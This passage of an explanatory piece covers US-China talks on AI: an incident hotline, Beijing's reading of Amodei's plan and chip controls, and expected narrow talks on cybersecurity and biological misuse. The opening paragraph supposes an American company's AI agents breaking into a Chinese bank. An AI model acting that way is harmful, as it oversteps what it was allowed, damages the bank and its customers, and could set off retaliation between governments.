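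The incident channel could be useful even without inspections. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, US officials could quickly tell Beijing that their government had not ordered an attack. China might not believe them, since a government could disguise a real attack as an accident. But an early call could give Chinese officials technical details to check before they retaliated. Amodei welcomed the hotline in his November essay.

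A Chinese promise to slow down is much further off. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's support for tighter chip controls makes that charge easy for Beijing to believe. American officials can reply that they have no reason to supply chips to a rival that has promised nothing. They may eventually have to choose between keeping the controls whatever China does and easing them somewhat in return for inspections.

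Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one to two years and to begin with narrow subjects such as cybersecurity and biological misuse. Nuclear, biological and radiological dangers may be the easiest to discuss, because neither country wants terrorists to be able to cause them and the Energy Department has already tested models for nuclear risks. Cybersecurity is harder, since American officials accuse China of hacking infrastructure and distilling American models.

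The two sides were due to hold their next exchange by November. Late that month, Zvi wrote that there were "going to be some joint guardrails", but this brief remark is weak evidence of a binding agreement. The firmest results so far are the hotline and the commitment to further talks, neither of which limits how fast anyone may train a model.
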